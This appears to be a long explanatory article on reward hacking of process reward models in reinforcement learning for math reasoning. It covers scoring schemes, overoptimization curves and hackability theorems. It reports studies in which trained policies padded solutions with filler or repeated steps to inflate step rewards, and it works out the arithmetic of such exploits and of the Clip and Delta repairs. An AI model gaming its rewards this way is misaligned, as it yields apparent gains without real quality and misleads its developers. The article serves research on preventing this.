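# Do process reward models inevitably get hacked in reinforcement learning? The claim and the conflicting evidence

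## What a process reward model scores, and what counts as hacking it

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written solution, not only its final answer. Researchers build PRMs mostly for mathematics and code, where a large language model writes a long chain of reasoning and one wrong step can invalidate the steps after it. They use the scores to choose among several finished solutions or to train the language model by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and each update makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy.

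Researchers disagree about using process reward models (PRMs) in training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, wrote in January 2025 that this inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward while the quality that the reward should measure stalls or falls. Other groups have reported stable training and better accuracy. The disagreement is partly about terms. Researchers use "process score", the number a PRM gives to a step, for at least three different quantities, and "inevitable" can be read in at least three ways, some much easier to defend than others.

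### One solution, scored three ways

A step is usually a line of the solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study, uses a school problem as its example. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. The task is to find the numerator, which is 14. The solution below goes wrong at the fourth step, which fails to double the 7. The scores are invented for illustration.

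| Step | Is the step correct? | Chance of reaching 14 from here | Change in that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (problem only) | | 0.80 | |
| Call the numerator x. | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| The denominator is 3x − 7. | 0.98 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. | 0.97 | 0.90 | +0.05 |
| So 5x = 6x − 7. | 0.03 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| So x = 7. | unclear | 0.00 | −0.10 |

Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM to predict whether each step is correct. They scored a whole solution by multiplying the step scores, which gives the probability that every step is right (about 0.03 for the four scored steps above). The last step follows validly from a false line, so it has no clear correctness score. For this reason, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses labels that mark only the position of the first error.

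A step's chance of leading to the correct answer is different from whether the step itself is correct. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) use this chance, which reinforcement-learning researchers call a value, to define a step's quality. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object to mixing the two in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They argue that a PRM should judge the current step, while a value model predicts future success. Researchers still use "PRM" for both.

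In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that a process reward model should score how much a step changes the chance of success. Their example has two partial solutions, one more promising than the other. The next step lowers the promising solution's chance of success by 0.05 and raises the other's by 0.20. A search that keeps whatever has the highest chance of success would still keep the first step and drop the second.

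The choice matters a great deal once a policy trains on the scores. Take a step that merely restates the question. It is correct, so it earns a high correctness score. It leaves the chance of success where it was, so on an easy problem it earns a high value too. Its progress score is zero. Setlur and colleagues saw the consequence when they used success chances as the reward, estimated with a strong "prover", a separate model that tries to finish the solution. The resulting policies only rephrased the question and never solved it. A strong prover can succeed from almost anywhere, so almost any opening line scored well. (Measuring progress with such a prover doesn't help much either, since the change is then close to zero at nearly every step.)

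Human labellers met a milder version of the same problem. In the first phase of Lightman and colleagues' data collection, labellers extended solutions one acceptable step at a time, and many got stuck in endless runs of steps that "said reasonable things but made frustratingly slow progress". This happened without any policy being trained, because steps that are correct but useless are easy to produce.

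### Where the labels come from

A PRM learns from examples of scored steps, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists three common sources: human annotation, sampled completions and automated judging.

The best-known human dataset is Lightman and colleagues' PRM800K, with about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative, and had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a screening set before joining the main phase. Even so, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, reports that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong.

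Sampling replaces the human with a list of known correct answers. Wang and colleagues take a partial solution, have a language model complete it eight times, and count how many completions reach the right answer. A "soft" label is the fraction that succeed. A "hard" label is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 otherwise, so a step with two successes out of eight gets a soft label of 0.25 and a hard label of 1. These labels can be misleading because the completing model can fix mistakes. If one completion of the faulty fourth step above corrects the undoubled 7 and reaches 14, the hard label marks that step as good. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) identifies this kind of false positive as a source of poor PRMs.

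Automated judging asks a strong language model whether each step is right. Zhang and colleagues compared the three sources of step labels on ProcessBench, a test in which a model must find the first wrong step or confirm that there is none. A PRM trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples had an F1 score of 56.5, a measure that balances performance on flawed and correct solutions. With 860,000 samples, a PRM scored 46.5 when trained on judge labels and 40.1 when trained on labels from sampled completions. When the same PRMs picked the best of eight finished solutions, the order reversed, with accuracy of 65.9% for sampling, 65.3% for the judge and 64.9% for human labels. A majority vote among the eight answers got 66.2%.

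So a PRM can score slightly better than another at picking right answers but be much worse at finding wrong steps. Validating a PRM by its picks and then training on it is risky, because a policy could learn to make the errors the PRM overlooks. Even the PRM trained on human labels found the first error in only 29.8% of flawed solutions to the hardest problems in the test.

PRMs also differ in how they score a step. A discriminative PRM outputs the score directly, while a generative PRM first writes out a check of the step (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Process Reward Models*).

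### How scores become updates

The return is the total reward that training credits to a step or to a whole solution. An answer reward is a single number, which the policy receives at the end if its final answer matches the answer key. A PRM scores every step, so training needs a credit assignment rule to turn these scores into returns. *DeepSeekMath* rescales the scores and credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Other methods use the lowest score instead of the sum.

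Training then compares each return with a baseline, usually the average for other solutions to the same problem. The difference is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the tokens (the word fragments the model writes) more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Three algorithms recur in this literature:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network to predict the return from each point in the solution, uses that as the baseline, and limits how far one update can push the policy.
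- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which *Back to Basics* (2024) applied to language models, uses the average reward of the other attempts at the same problem.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization), from *DeepSeekMath*, subtracts the average of the whole group of attempts and divides by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a policy makes four attempts at a problem and only one is right, with reward 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Under RLOO, the right attempt has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has −1/3. Under GRPO, the advantages are about 1.73 and −0.58. If all four are wrong, an answer reward gives every attempt an advantage of zero, and the policy learns nothing from the problem. A PRM will usually still rank the four, and training will push the policy toward the highest-scoring wrong solution. Process scores are attractive mainly because they provide this signal on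 hard problems, where right answers are rare, but a mistaken PRM can also do the most damage there.

Many training runs add a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. Both *Math-Shepherd* and *DeepSeekMath* used this KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04. It has since become less common. Many training setups for reasoning models switch it off entirely, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

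### Ranking with a PRM is not training on one

Lightman and colleagues drew up to 1,860 solutions per problem from a fixed model and used their PRM to choose one. This method solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and the PRM's lead over majority voting widened as the number of candidates grew. The researchers never trained a policy on the PRM's scores, so the model writing the solutions did not adapt to the PRM, and a flaw in the PRM mattered only if one of the sampled solutions happened to trigger it. The results are therefore good evidence that the PRM could rank that model's solutions, but much weaker evidence about reinforcement learning.

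In reinforcement learning, the policy moves toward whatever scored well, and the next batch of solutions comes from the changed policy. Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared this with choosing the best of many samples, using reward models that score whole responses. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples corresponds to a KL divergence from the original policy of about 6 nats (the natural-logarithm unit), and choosing from 60,000 raises it only to about 10. In reinforcement learning without a penalty on this divergence, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, conclude that as the policy moves, the reward model has to score text that is less and less like its training data.

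Ranking samples with a reward model can also lead to hacking. Leo Gao and colleagues found that as the number of samples to choose from grew, true quality first rose and then fell. But ranking needs a lot of samples to move as far from the starting model as an ordinary training run does.

### A working test for hacking

The practical test for hacking compares two curves from the same training run: the average process score of the policy's solutions and the policy's accuracy against an answer key. If process scores rise while accuracy stalls or falls, the policy is hacking the PRM.

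A fall is fairly clear evidence, but a stall is more ambiguous because the policy may have reached the limit of what it can learn from those problems. The obvious control is a second run from the same starting model with only the answer reward. If that run keeps improving past the point where the PRM run stopped, the PRM probably caused the stall.

The test can also miss hacking. Zhang and colleagues point out that policies often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, and accuracy counts those solutions as successes. A policy could therefore learn to write bad steps that get high PRM scores while its accuracy doesn't drop.

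*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking differently. Optimizing the stand-in reward must break its correlation with the true reward and also leave the policy worse than the starting model. Suppose a run's accuracy climbs from 50% to 60% and then falls to 55% while its process scores keep rising. The fall is hacking by the two-curve test but not by this definition, because the policy is still more accurate than the starting model.

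### Three readings of "inevitable"

The weakest reading is that an exploitable flaw always exists. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved something close to this. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns of a policy under the two rewards. Their example is a robot whose owner values three clean rooms equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, a policy that cleans the attic beats one that cleans the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner prefers the latter. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible. That safe case depends on the robot having a short list of fixed plans. Once policies can mix actions with any probabilities,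 the only unhackable pairs are trivial: one reward is constant, or both rank all policies the same way. For finite sets of policies, useful exceptions do exist, under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects.

Training adjusts a language model's probabilities continuously, so the pessimistic case is probably the closer match. But the theorem is not specific to PRMs, and it applies equally to an answer reward that stands in for sound reasoning. Skalse and colleagues also make no assumption about the path that training takes, so their result leaves open whether a policy would ever reach a flaw in the reward. A single wrong solution with a high score is enough to support this reading, because it exposes such a flaw. Refuting it would require a PRM that ranks every possible policy exactly as accuracy does, which nobody should expect from a learned model. The claim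 is therefore almost certainly true, but it is of little use to a developer deciding whether to train on a PRM.

A stronger reading is that ordinary training will find the flaw if it runs long enough. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes the hacking of imperfect rewards as a fundamental problem, though it says only that strong optimization "tends to" cause it. The claim would gain support if runs with different PRMs, policies and problem sets all broke down when researchers extended them. Evidence against it would be runs that go well past the point where comparable ones broke, with accuracy still rising alongside process scores. Results from outside language models are mixed. In experiments cited by Skalse and colleagues, Alexander Pan and colleagues (2022) wrote flawed rewards by hand for nine settings and got hacking in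 five. No finite run can refute a claim about training "long enough", so the claim needs a training budget. A reasonable one is the point at which a run on the answer reward alone stops improving.

The strongest reading, and the one that matters most in practice, is that no measure prevents hacking with a reasonable amount of resources. It would gain support if every candidate remedy failed within that budget or needed more resources than the process scores justified. A single remedy that needed few resources and prevented hacking across several models and PRMs would refute it.

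The early evidence on the KL penalty is mixed. In Leo Gao and colleagues' experiments, it acted like early stopping, in that true quality at a given distance from the starting model was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend heavily on training settings. Pan and colleagues likewise judge the penalty inadequate on its own. *Correlated Proxies*, however, reports both a proof and experiments in which a related penalty, based on how often the trained policy and the starting model visit each situation, lets the trained policy beat the starting model on the true reward. That is some evidence against the strongest reading of the claim, but a developer with an answer key can already beat the starting model without a PRM. The relevant comparison is between a PRM plus its safeguard and the answer reward alone, using the same amount of compute.

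## 2022 to early 2024: early gains from step-level rewards, and early warnings

The researchers who first studied PRMs worried more about rewarding final answers than about rewarding individual steps. Lightman and colleagues called process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas a policy trained on outcomes might learn to exploit its reward signal. In a 2022 DeepMind study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues made a related argument about a hypothetical AI assistant. An assistant trained on users' overall satisfaction can increase its reward by nudging users toward preferences that are easy to satisfy. Training it on ratings of each separate action removes this incentive, because an action's later effects on users don't add to the reward.

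Lightman and colleagues had no training results to support the safety claim, since they only ranked solutions and left reinforcement learning against their PRM as a natural next step. Their data collection also suggests that high-scoring mistakes were easy to find. To get informative labels, they sampled many solutions per problem and sent labellers the wrong-answer solutions that their current PRM scored highest. They then retrained the PRM and repeated the process, for ten rounds. Reinforcement learning against a frozen PRM runs a similar search, but without retraining the PRM on the mistakes it finds.

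### The early training runs

Three early papers reported gains from training with learned rewards. The table gives their main results on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Accuracy is based on a single attempt per problem.

| Study | Policy | Reward model | Algorithm and length | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | 70B model fine-tuned on worked solutions | PRM with human labels on 1,560 solutions, frozen | Expert iteration, best of 5 rounds | GSM8K: 58.9% to 65.6% |
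| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 7B PRM with labels from sampled completions, frozen | PPO, length not given | GSM8K: 77.9% to 84.1%; MATH: 28.6% to 33.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B | Same PRM | PPO, length not given | GSM8K: 66.6% to 73.2%; MATH: 19.2% to 21.6% |
| *DeepSeekMath* | DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B | 7B reward model, type not given | GRPO, about 144,000 questions with 64 attempts each | GSM8K: 82.9% to 88.2%; MATH: 46.8% to 51.7% |

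Uesato and colleagues used expert iteration, a gentler procedure than PPO or GRPO. At each step of a solution, the policy wrote 96 candidates, and the researchers continued from the one with the highest process score. They then fine-tuned the policy to imitate the finished solutions. The PRM run gained 6.7 points, while a run that imitated solutions with correct answers, without any reward model, gained 6.1. The gap was larger under majority voting over 96 attempts, where the PRM run reached 82.4% and the answer-only run 79.8%.

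Uesato and colleagues also paid people to look for wrong steps in solutions that reached the right answer. One policy trained only on answers counted face masks correctly through a line saying that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day". When the PRM chose among samples, 3.5% of correct-answer solutions contained an error before the policy was trained with PRM rewards, and 3.8% did afterward. The uncertainty on both figures is several percentage points, so the training had no measurable effect on reasoning quality.

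This is not good evidence that PRM training is stable. Each round fine-tuned a fresh copy of the starting policy, which limited how far the weights could drift. The researchers also kept whichever of the five rounds had the lowest test error, so the results wouldn't show a late decline.

Wang and colleagues came closer to the kind of training that people later argued about. They used PPO with a PRM that rewarded the policy at the end of every step, and compared this with PPO using an outcome reward model, which learns to predict whether a whole solution is right. Mistral-7B gained 6.2 points on GSM8K and 4.4 on MATH with the PRM, compared with 3.9 and 2.7 with the outcome reward model. The PRM also produced larger gains for LLaMA2-7B. This is decent evidence that step-level scores can beat a learned score for the whole solution. But Wang and colleagues didn't run PPO with rewards based on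 the answer key itself, which would have been a more relevant baseline.

Their paper also contains an early sign of trouble. Wang and colleagues used reward models to pick one of 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, both before and after PPO. The PRM's picks were more accurate than majority voting before PPO (37.3% vs. 35.1%) but less accurate afterwards (41.1% vs. 42.3%). They suggest that the initial reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy.

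A more worrying explanation is that the policy had learned to make errors that the PRM misses. The outcome reward model offers a rough check, because this policy never trained on its scores. That model went from 1.3 points ahead of majority voting to 1.0 point behind, so most of the deterioration probably wasn't specific to the PRM. One point is only five problems, so these comparisons are imprecise. Whatever the cause, a PRM that ranks solutions worse than majority voting is a doubtful source of further reward.

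Model size seems to matter. When Wang and colleagues paired solution-writing models with reward models of equal size, the 7B reward models chose worse solutions as the number of candidates grew, while the 70B ones kept choosing better ones. The PRM in their PPO runs had 7B parameters.

The *DeepSeekMath* result is harder to credit to process scores. *DeepSeekMath* describes GRPO both with one score per solution and with a PRM's score for each step, but doesn't specify which version produced the 7B run's gains. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) lists that run as using an outcome reward model. The direct comparison between the two versions used a 1.3B policy, and the step-level version scored higher on both benchmarks. But both versions relied on learned rewards. The closest thing to an answer reward was a method that reinforced every correct solution equally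 and never penalized wrong ones. GRPO beat it, but the missing penalty could explain that as easily as the reward model could.

*DeepSeekMath* also includes an early test of retraining the reward model, which other groups took much further from 2025. After a period of training, the researchers built new reward-model data from the current policy's solutions, mixed in 10% of the old data, and continued training. Two rounds improved the 7B policy, mostly in the first round. Each round also reset the KL penalty to measure distance from the current policy instead of the original one, which let the policy move further from the original. The retrained reward model may therefore account for only part of the improvement.

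The paper warns that existing algorithms rely fully on the reward signal even though nobody can guarantee its reliability on complex tasks, and it calls for reward models that generalize to unfamiliar questions. It still lists better PRMs among the most important directions for future work. DeepSeek researchers co-wrote both this paper and *Math-Shepherd*, so the company's much more negative verdict on PRMs in January 2025 came from a group with unusually good early results.

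One early attempt, *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Sarah Pan, Lialin and colleagues, 2023), mostly failed. The researchers used PPO to train OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with a 300M-parameter PRM trained on PRM800K. They gave a single reward at the end of each solution, and tried computing it as the average, product, maximum or minimum of the step scores. All four methods lowered accuracy on MATH. On GSM8K the maximum did best, with a 33% relative gain, although it can give a high reward to a solution with one good step and many bad ones. A reward model trained on the same data as the PRM, but to predict whether a solution contained any wrong step, produced a relative gain of nearly 20% on MATH.

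These percentages describe very few problems. The MATH test had about 500 questions, and one PRM-trained policy, from a side experiment using only MATH prompts, solved 2.6%, or about 13. Sarah Pan and colleagues also didn't report how process scores moved during training, so the drop on MATH could be hacking or a small PRM giving poor guidance from the start. Their result is better evidence that the credit assignment rule matters than that policies exploit PRMs.

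### The overoptimization curve

The early PRM papers report little about what happens if training continues. Leo Gao and colleagues had already studied this in 2022, using reward models that scored whole responses to general instructions, not individual steps. To measure true quality cheaply, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They used this model to label which of two responses was better, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they trained policies on a proxy's scores, in most cases with no KL penalty, and tracked the larger model's score as the true reward.

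The true reward rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. The gain in true reward under reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. A larger $\alpha$ means that the true reward climbs faster, and a larger $\beta$ means that the gains erode sooner. (The formula can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.) Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

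$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gain peaks at about 1.8 when $d^* = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20 nats. At $d = 10$ (100 nats), the gain has fallen to 0.8. Beyond $d \approx 12.2$ (about 148 nats), the policy is worse than it was before training.

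Under the formula, stopping too early loses much less of the gain than stopping too late. The policy has 85% of the maximum gain at half the peak distance and 61% at twice the peak distance, whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Without a KL penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a developer who stopped at half the ideal number of steps would lose fairly little.

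Larger reward models did better because their $\beta$ was lower, while their $\alpha$ was about the same as that of smaller ones. The peak is very sensitive to $\beta$. In the example above, cutting $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to about 106 and raises the maximum gain from 1.8 to 3.1. A modestly better reward model could therefore allow much more training. This sensitivity also makes the peak hard to predict from a rough estimate of $\beta$.

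More training data for the reward model also raised the true reward and reduced overoptimization, though less predictably. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Leo Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for data size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size performed barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but training on the same data four times didn't. The true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although the larger policy had less to gain.

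The rise and fall seems more general than this exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic in $d$, which also rises and then falls, fits their results about equally well.

Leo Gao and colleagues show that random noise in a reward model isn't enough to cause the fall in true reward, at least under simple assumptions. If the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then half of any increase in the score is real. Selecting for high scores is then inefficient but still raises the true reward. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to responses unlike the reward model's training data. If the same holds for PRMs, randomly mislabelled steps should do less damage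 than a consistent blind spot. The false positives in labels from sampled completions could create such a blind spot.

Leo Gao and colleagues also worked out what their formula implies for retraining the reward model. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, the gain becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

This moves the peak to $k$ times the original distance and multiplies the maximum gain by $k$. Two stages, as in *DeepSeekMath*, would double both. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same at each stage and that the distances add up. They tested neither assumption, and they expected the calculation to fail once the stages became very short. Even if both assumptions hold, retraining only delays the peak.

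It's unclear how well this transfers to PRMs. A PRM gives many scores per solution, and the policy can influence the number of steps, so the constants and perhaps the shape of the curve could differ. The early gains are consistent with the same rise and fall, because a run that ends before the peak would look like a success. Neither Wang and colleagues nor *DeepSeekMath* reports how far the policy had moved from its starting point.

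The curve is also less of a problem in mathematics than in general assistance, where measuring true quality takes expensive human judgements. A developer with an answer key can check accuracy on held-out problems throughout training and keep the best version of the policy, so a later collapse wastes compute but does little other harm. The early papers barely tested whether peak accuracy is higher with a PRM than with the answer reward alone.

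### What the hackability theorem rules out

Skalse and colleagues found that, among all stochastic policies (those that can mix actions with any probabilities), the only unhackable pairs of rewards are trivial. Either one reward is the same for every policy, or both rank all policies identically. This can be shown for policies that can pick a plan at random and stick to it. If average process score and accuracy never disagree about which of two policies is better, then some policy is best on both measures and some policy is worst on both. Mixing these two in different proportions gives a scale from worst to best. If another policy had the process score of a mixture that uses the best policy 80% of the time, but the accuracy of a 40% mixture, it would have a higher process score and lower accuracy than a 60% mixture, so the two measures would disagree. Every policy must therefore sit at the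 same point on the scale by both measures, which means the PRM ranks policies exactly as accuracy does.

Skalse and colleagues use a geometric proof to reach the same conclusion for policies without memory. The conclusion still holds when they exclude policies that score badly on the proxy, or consider only nearly deterministic ones.

Skalse and colleagues proved that finite sets of policies, by contrast, generally allow rewards that are imperfect but unhackable. For example, a PRM might give equal scores to two saved versions of a policy with accuracies of 50% and 55%, and a higher score to a third with 60%. The PRM is imperfect because it misses the difference between the first two, but switching between these versions can never raise the process score while lowering accuracy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gets a guarantee for its own method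 by comparing only two policies, the reference policy and the one that is optimal under the repaired reward. It proves that the repaired and true rewards don't rank these two in opposite orders. The guarantee doesn't cover the policies in between, but it does address whether full optimization would leave the developer worse off than the reference policy.

Any realistic PRM is hackable in this sense, but that is less alarming than it sounds, partly because the definition counts disagreements that do little harm. For example, a PRM that gives a low score to an unusual but brilliant proof is hackable, but the likely result is only that the policy never learns to write such proofs. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

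The theorem also doesn't show when, if ever, training would find a flaw. Skalse and colleagues recommend restricting the available policies or limiting the amount of optimization. Stopping training early is a simple way to limit optimization, but how much useful training this allows depends on the PRM and the policy.

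## October 2024: models that repeat easy steps to collect reward

In October 2024, two groups reported policies that had exploited a flaw of this kind during ordinary training. In both cases the policy learned to write harmless steps that did nothing to solve the problem, because those steps still earned reward. Jiaxuan Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, describe a policy that padded its solutions with filler, in one case with well over a hundred steps. Setlur and colleagues describe policies that began every solution with the same line, which added nothing. Each group then changed the reward, and the two changes are less similar than they look.

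### Adding process scores to an answer reward

Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues asked whether a learned reward helps when training already has an answer key. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on questions from the MathInstruct dataset, and tested it on MATH. A correct answer added 5 to the reward, each step added its process score, and the KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.1.

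The PRM started from the same 1.5B model and learned from hard labels like those in *Math-Shepherd*, based on completions generated by a larger model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct. These labels can't mark a step as useless. Adding an empty line to a sound partial solution barely changes the 7B model's ability to finish it, so the empty line is labeled correct.

The table shows accuracy on MATH after up to five epochs (passes through the training questions). Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Clip and Delta are the two repairs, explained below.

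| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Answer reward alone | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Plus an outcome reward model | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Plus process scores, epoch 1 | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Plus normalized process scores, epoch 2 | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Plus normalized process scores, epoch 5 | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| Plus process scores with Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
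| Plus process scores with Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Plus process scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues report first-epoch results for the run with raw process scores because its accuracy fell further in later epochs. That run ended up worse than the starting model, while the control run with only the answer reward improved on it, so this is hacking by either definition given earlier. After training with process scores, greedy decoding also did worse than sampling, though it had done better in the starting model. This would be expected if filler had become the policy's most likely output.

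The run with normalized scores, rescaled as in *DeepSeekMath*, shows that a short experiment can miss the problem. After two epochs, its accuracy was within a point of that of the run with the answer reward alone, but it dropped sharply from the third epoch.

The outcome reward model was harmless and useless. Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues suggest that it only estimates what the answer key already says exactly.

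### The arithmetic of filler

One of the hacked solutions is for a question that asks for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. Its first five steps are short phrases, such as "Understand pattern" and "Plug numbers into formula", that name parts of a solution without carrying them out. They score 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93. Later steps consist of only an emoji (0.20), the word "ready" (0.12) and the word "nothing" (0.13). The return for the whole solution was 146.42.

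The first five scores sum to 4.78, and a correct answer would add 5, for a total of 9.78. Ignoring the KL penalty, a wrong solution can exceed this by adding 42 filler steps at 0.12 each, which brings its total to 9.82. If the policy repeats its best line, which scores 0.98, six copies are enough.

A correct answer contributes about 3% of the 146.42 return, and the rest comes from step scores. Since no step can score above 1, reaching that return takes at least 142 steps. If most steps scored like the three above, it would take between about 700 and 1,200.

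A larger answer reward would help only up to a point. If the policy has room for 1,000 filler steps at 0.12 each, the answer reward has to exceed 120 to outweigh them. The five opening steps would then be worth about 4% as much as a right answer, so the process scores would hardly guide training.

Padding doesn't have to make answers wrong, because a policy could solve the problem first and pad afterwards. Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues don't isolate why accuracy still fell. One plausible reason is that differences in length outweighed the difference between right and wrong answers when PPO computed advantages. Some solutions may also have reached the length limit before giving an answer.

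The KL penalty did little to discourage filler steps. At a coefficient of 0.1, a filler step scoring 0.12 adds more reward than the penalty removes as long as the policy is less than about 3.3 times as likely to write it as the starting model was (0.1 × ln 3.3 ≈ 0.12). Language models readily continue repeated patterns, so once a solution contains a few filler lines, the starting model would probably have written more of them too, and each further line incurs little penalty.

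Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues conclude that the PRM can't recognize meaningless repetition as poor. Their example only partly supports this. The PRM ranked the steps sensibly, scoring the emoji and the single words far below the opening steps. These low-scoring steps still increased the return because every score is positive and the return adds them up. Subtracting 0.5 from every score would make each "ready" reduce the return by 0.38. But repeating a line that scores 0.98 would still add 0.48 each time, so 11 copies would outweigh the reward for a right answer.

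The problem also occurs outside mathematics. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer attempts or delayed endings. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the model in training wrote critiques and earned process reward when they resembled human ones. Late in training it wrote the same critique over and over, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then instructed the judge to check for repetition before comparing critiques. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) saw similar repetition in *Linking Process to Outcome* when they trained on standard PRMs without an answer key.

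### Clip and Delta

Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to stop the total reward from growing with the length of the solution. Let $s_k$ be the PRM's score for step $k$ of a solution with $K$ steps, and let $r_k$ be the reward that training uses in place of $s_k$.

Clip picks a threshold $\eta$, subtracts it from each score and discards anything positive:

$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

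Steps that score above the threshold earn no reward and steps below it are penalized, so a solution's total process reward cannot exceed zero.

Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one:

$$r_k = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ s_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

The last step gets no process reward because the answer reward already covers it. The table applies both rules to the five opening steps followed by two filler steps at 0.12. Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues don't give their value of $\eta$, so the table uses 0.95 for illustration. The returns exclude the answer reward.

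| Step | Score | Return from raw scores | Clip reward | Delta reward | Return under Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 5.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 4.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 3.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 2.11 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 1.17 | −0.02 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 6 (filler) | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.83 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 7 (filler) | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

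Under Clip, the five opening steps together lower the reward by 0.03, and each filler step lowers it by another 0.83. The 42 filler steps that used to earn as much reward as a right answer now subtract almost 35.

Delta works by cancellation. Let $c$ be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The return for any step before the last is

$$G_k = (s_k - s_{k+1}) + (s_{k+1} - s_{k+2}) + \dots + (s_{K-2} - s_{K-1}) + s_{K-1} + 5c = s_k + 5c$$

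All the terms between the first and last cancel out. Delta therefore credits each step with its own score, plus 5 if the answer is right, regardless of later scores. The total for the whole solution is the first step's score plus the answer reward, so the 42 filler steps add nothing.

The policy can still game a single step, because a confident but false line that scores 0.98 earns the full 0.98. The answer reward limits the damage on problems that the policy sometimes solves. Since a right answer earns 5, a trick that raises a step's score by 0.5 reduces the expected total reward if it lowers the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points (0.1 × 5 = 0.5). On problems that the policy never solves, the trick forfeits no answer reward.

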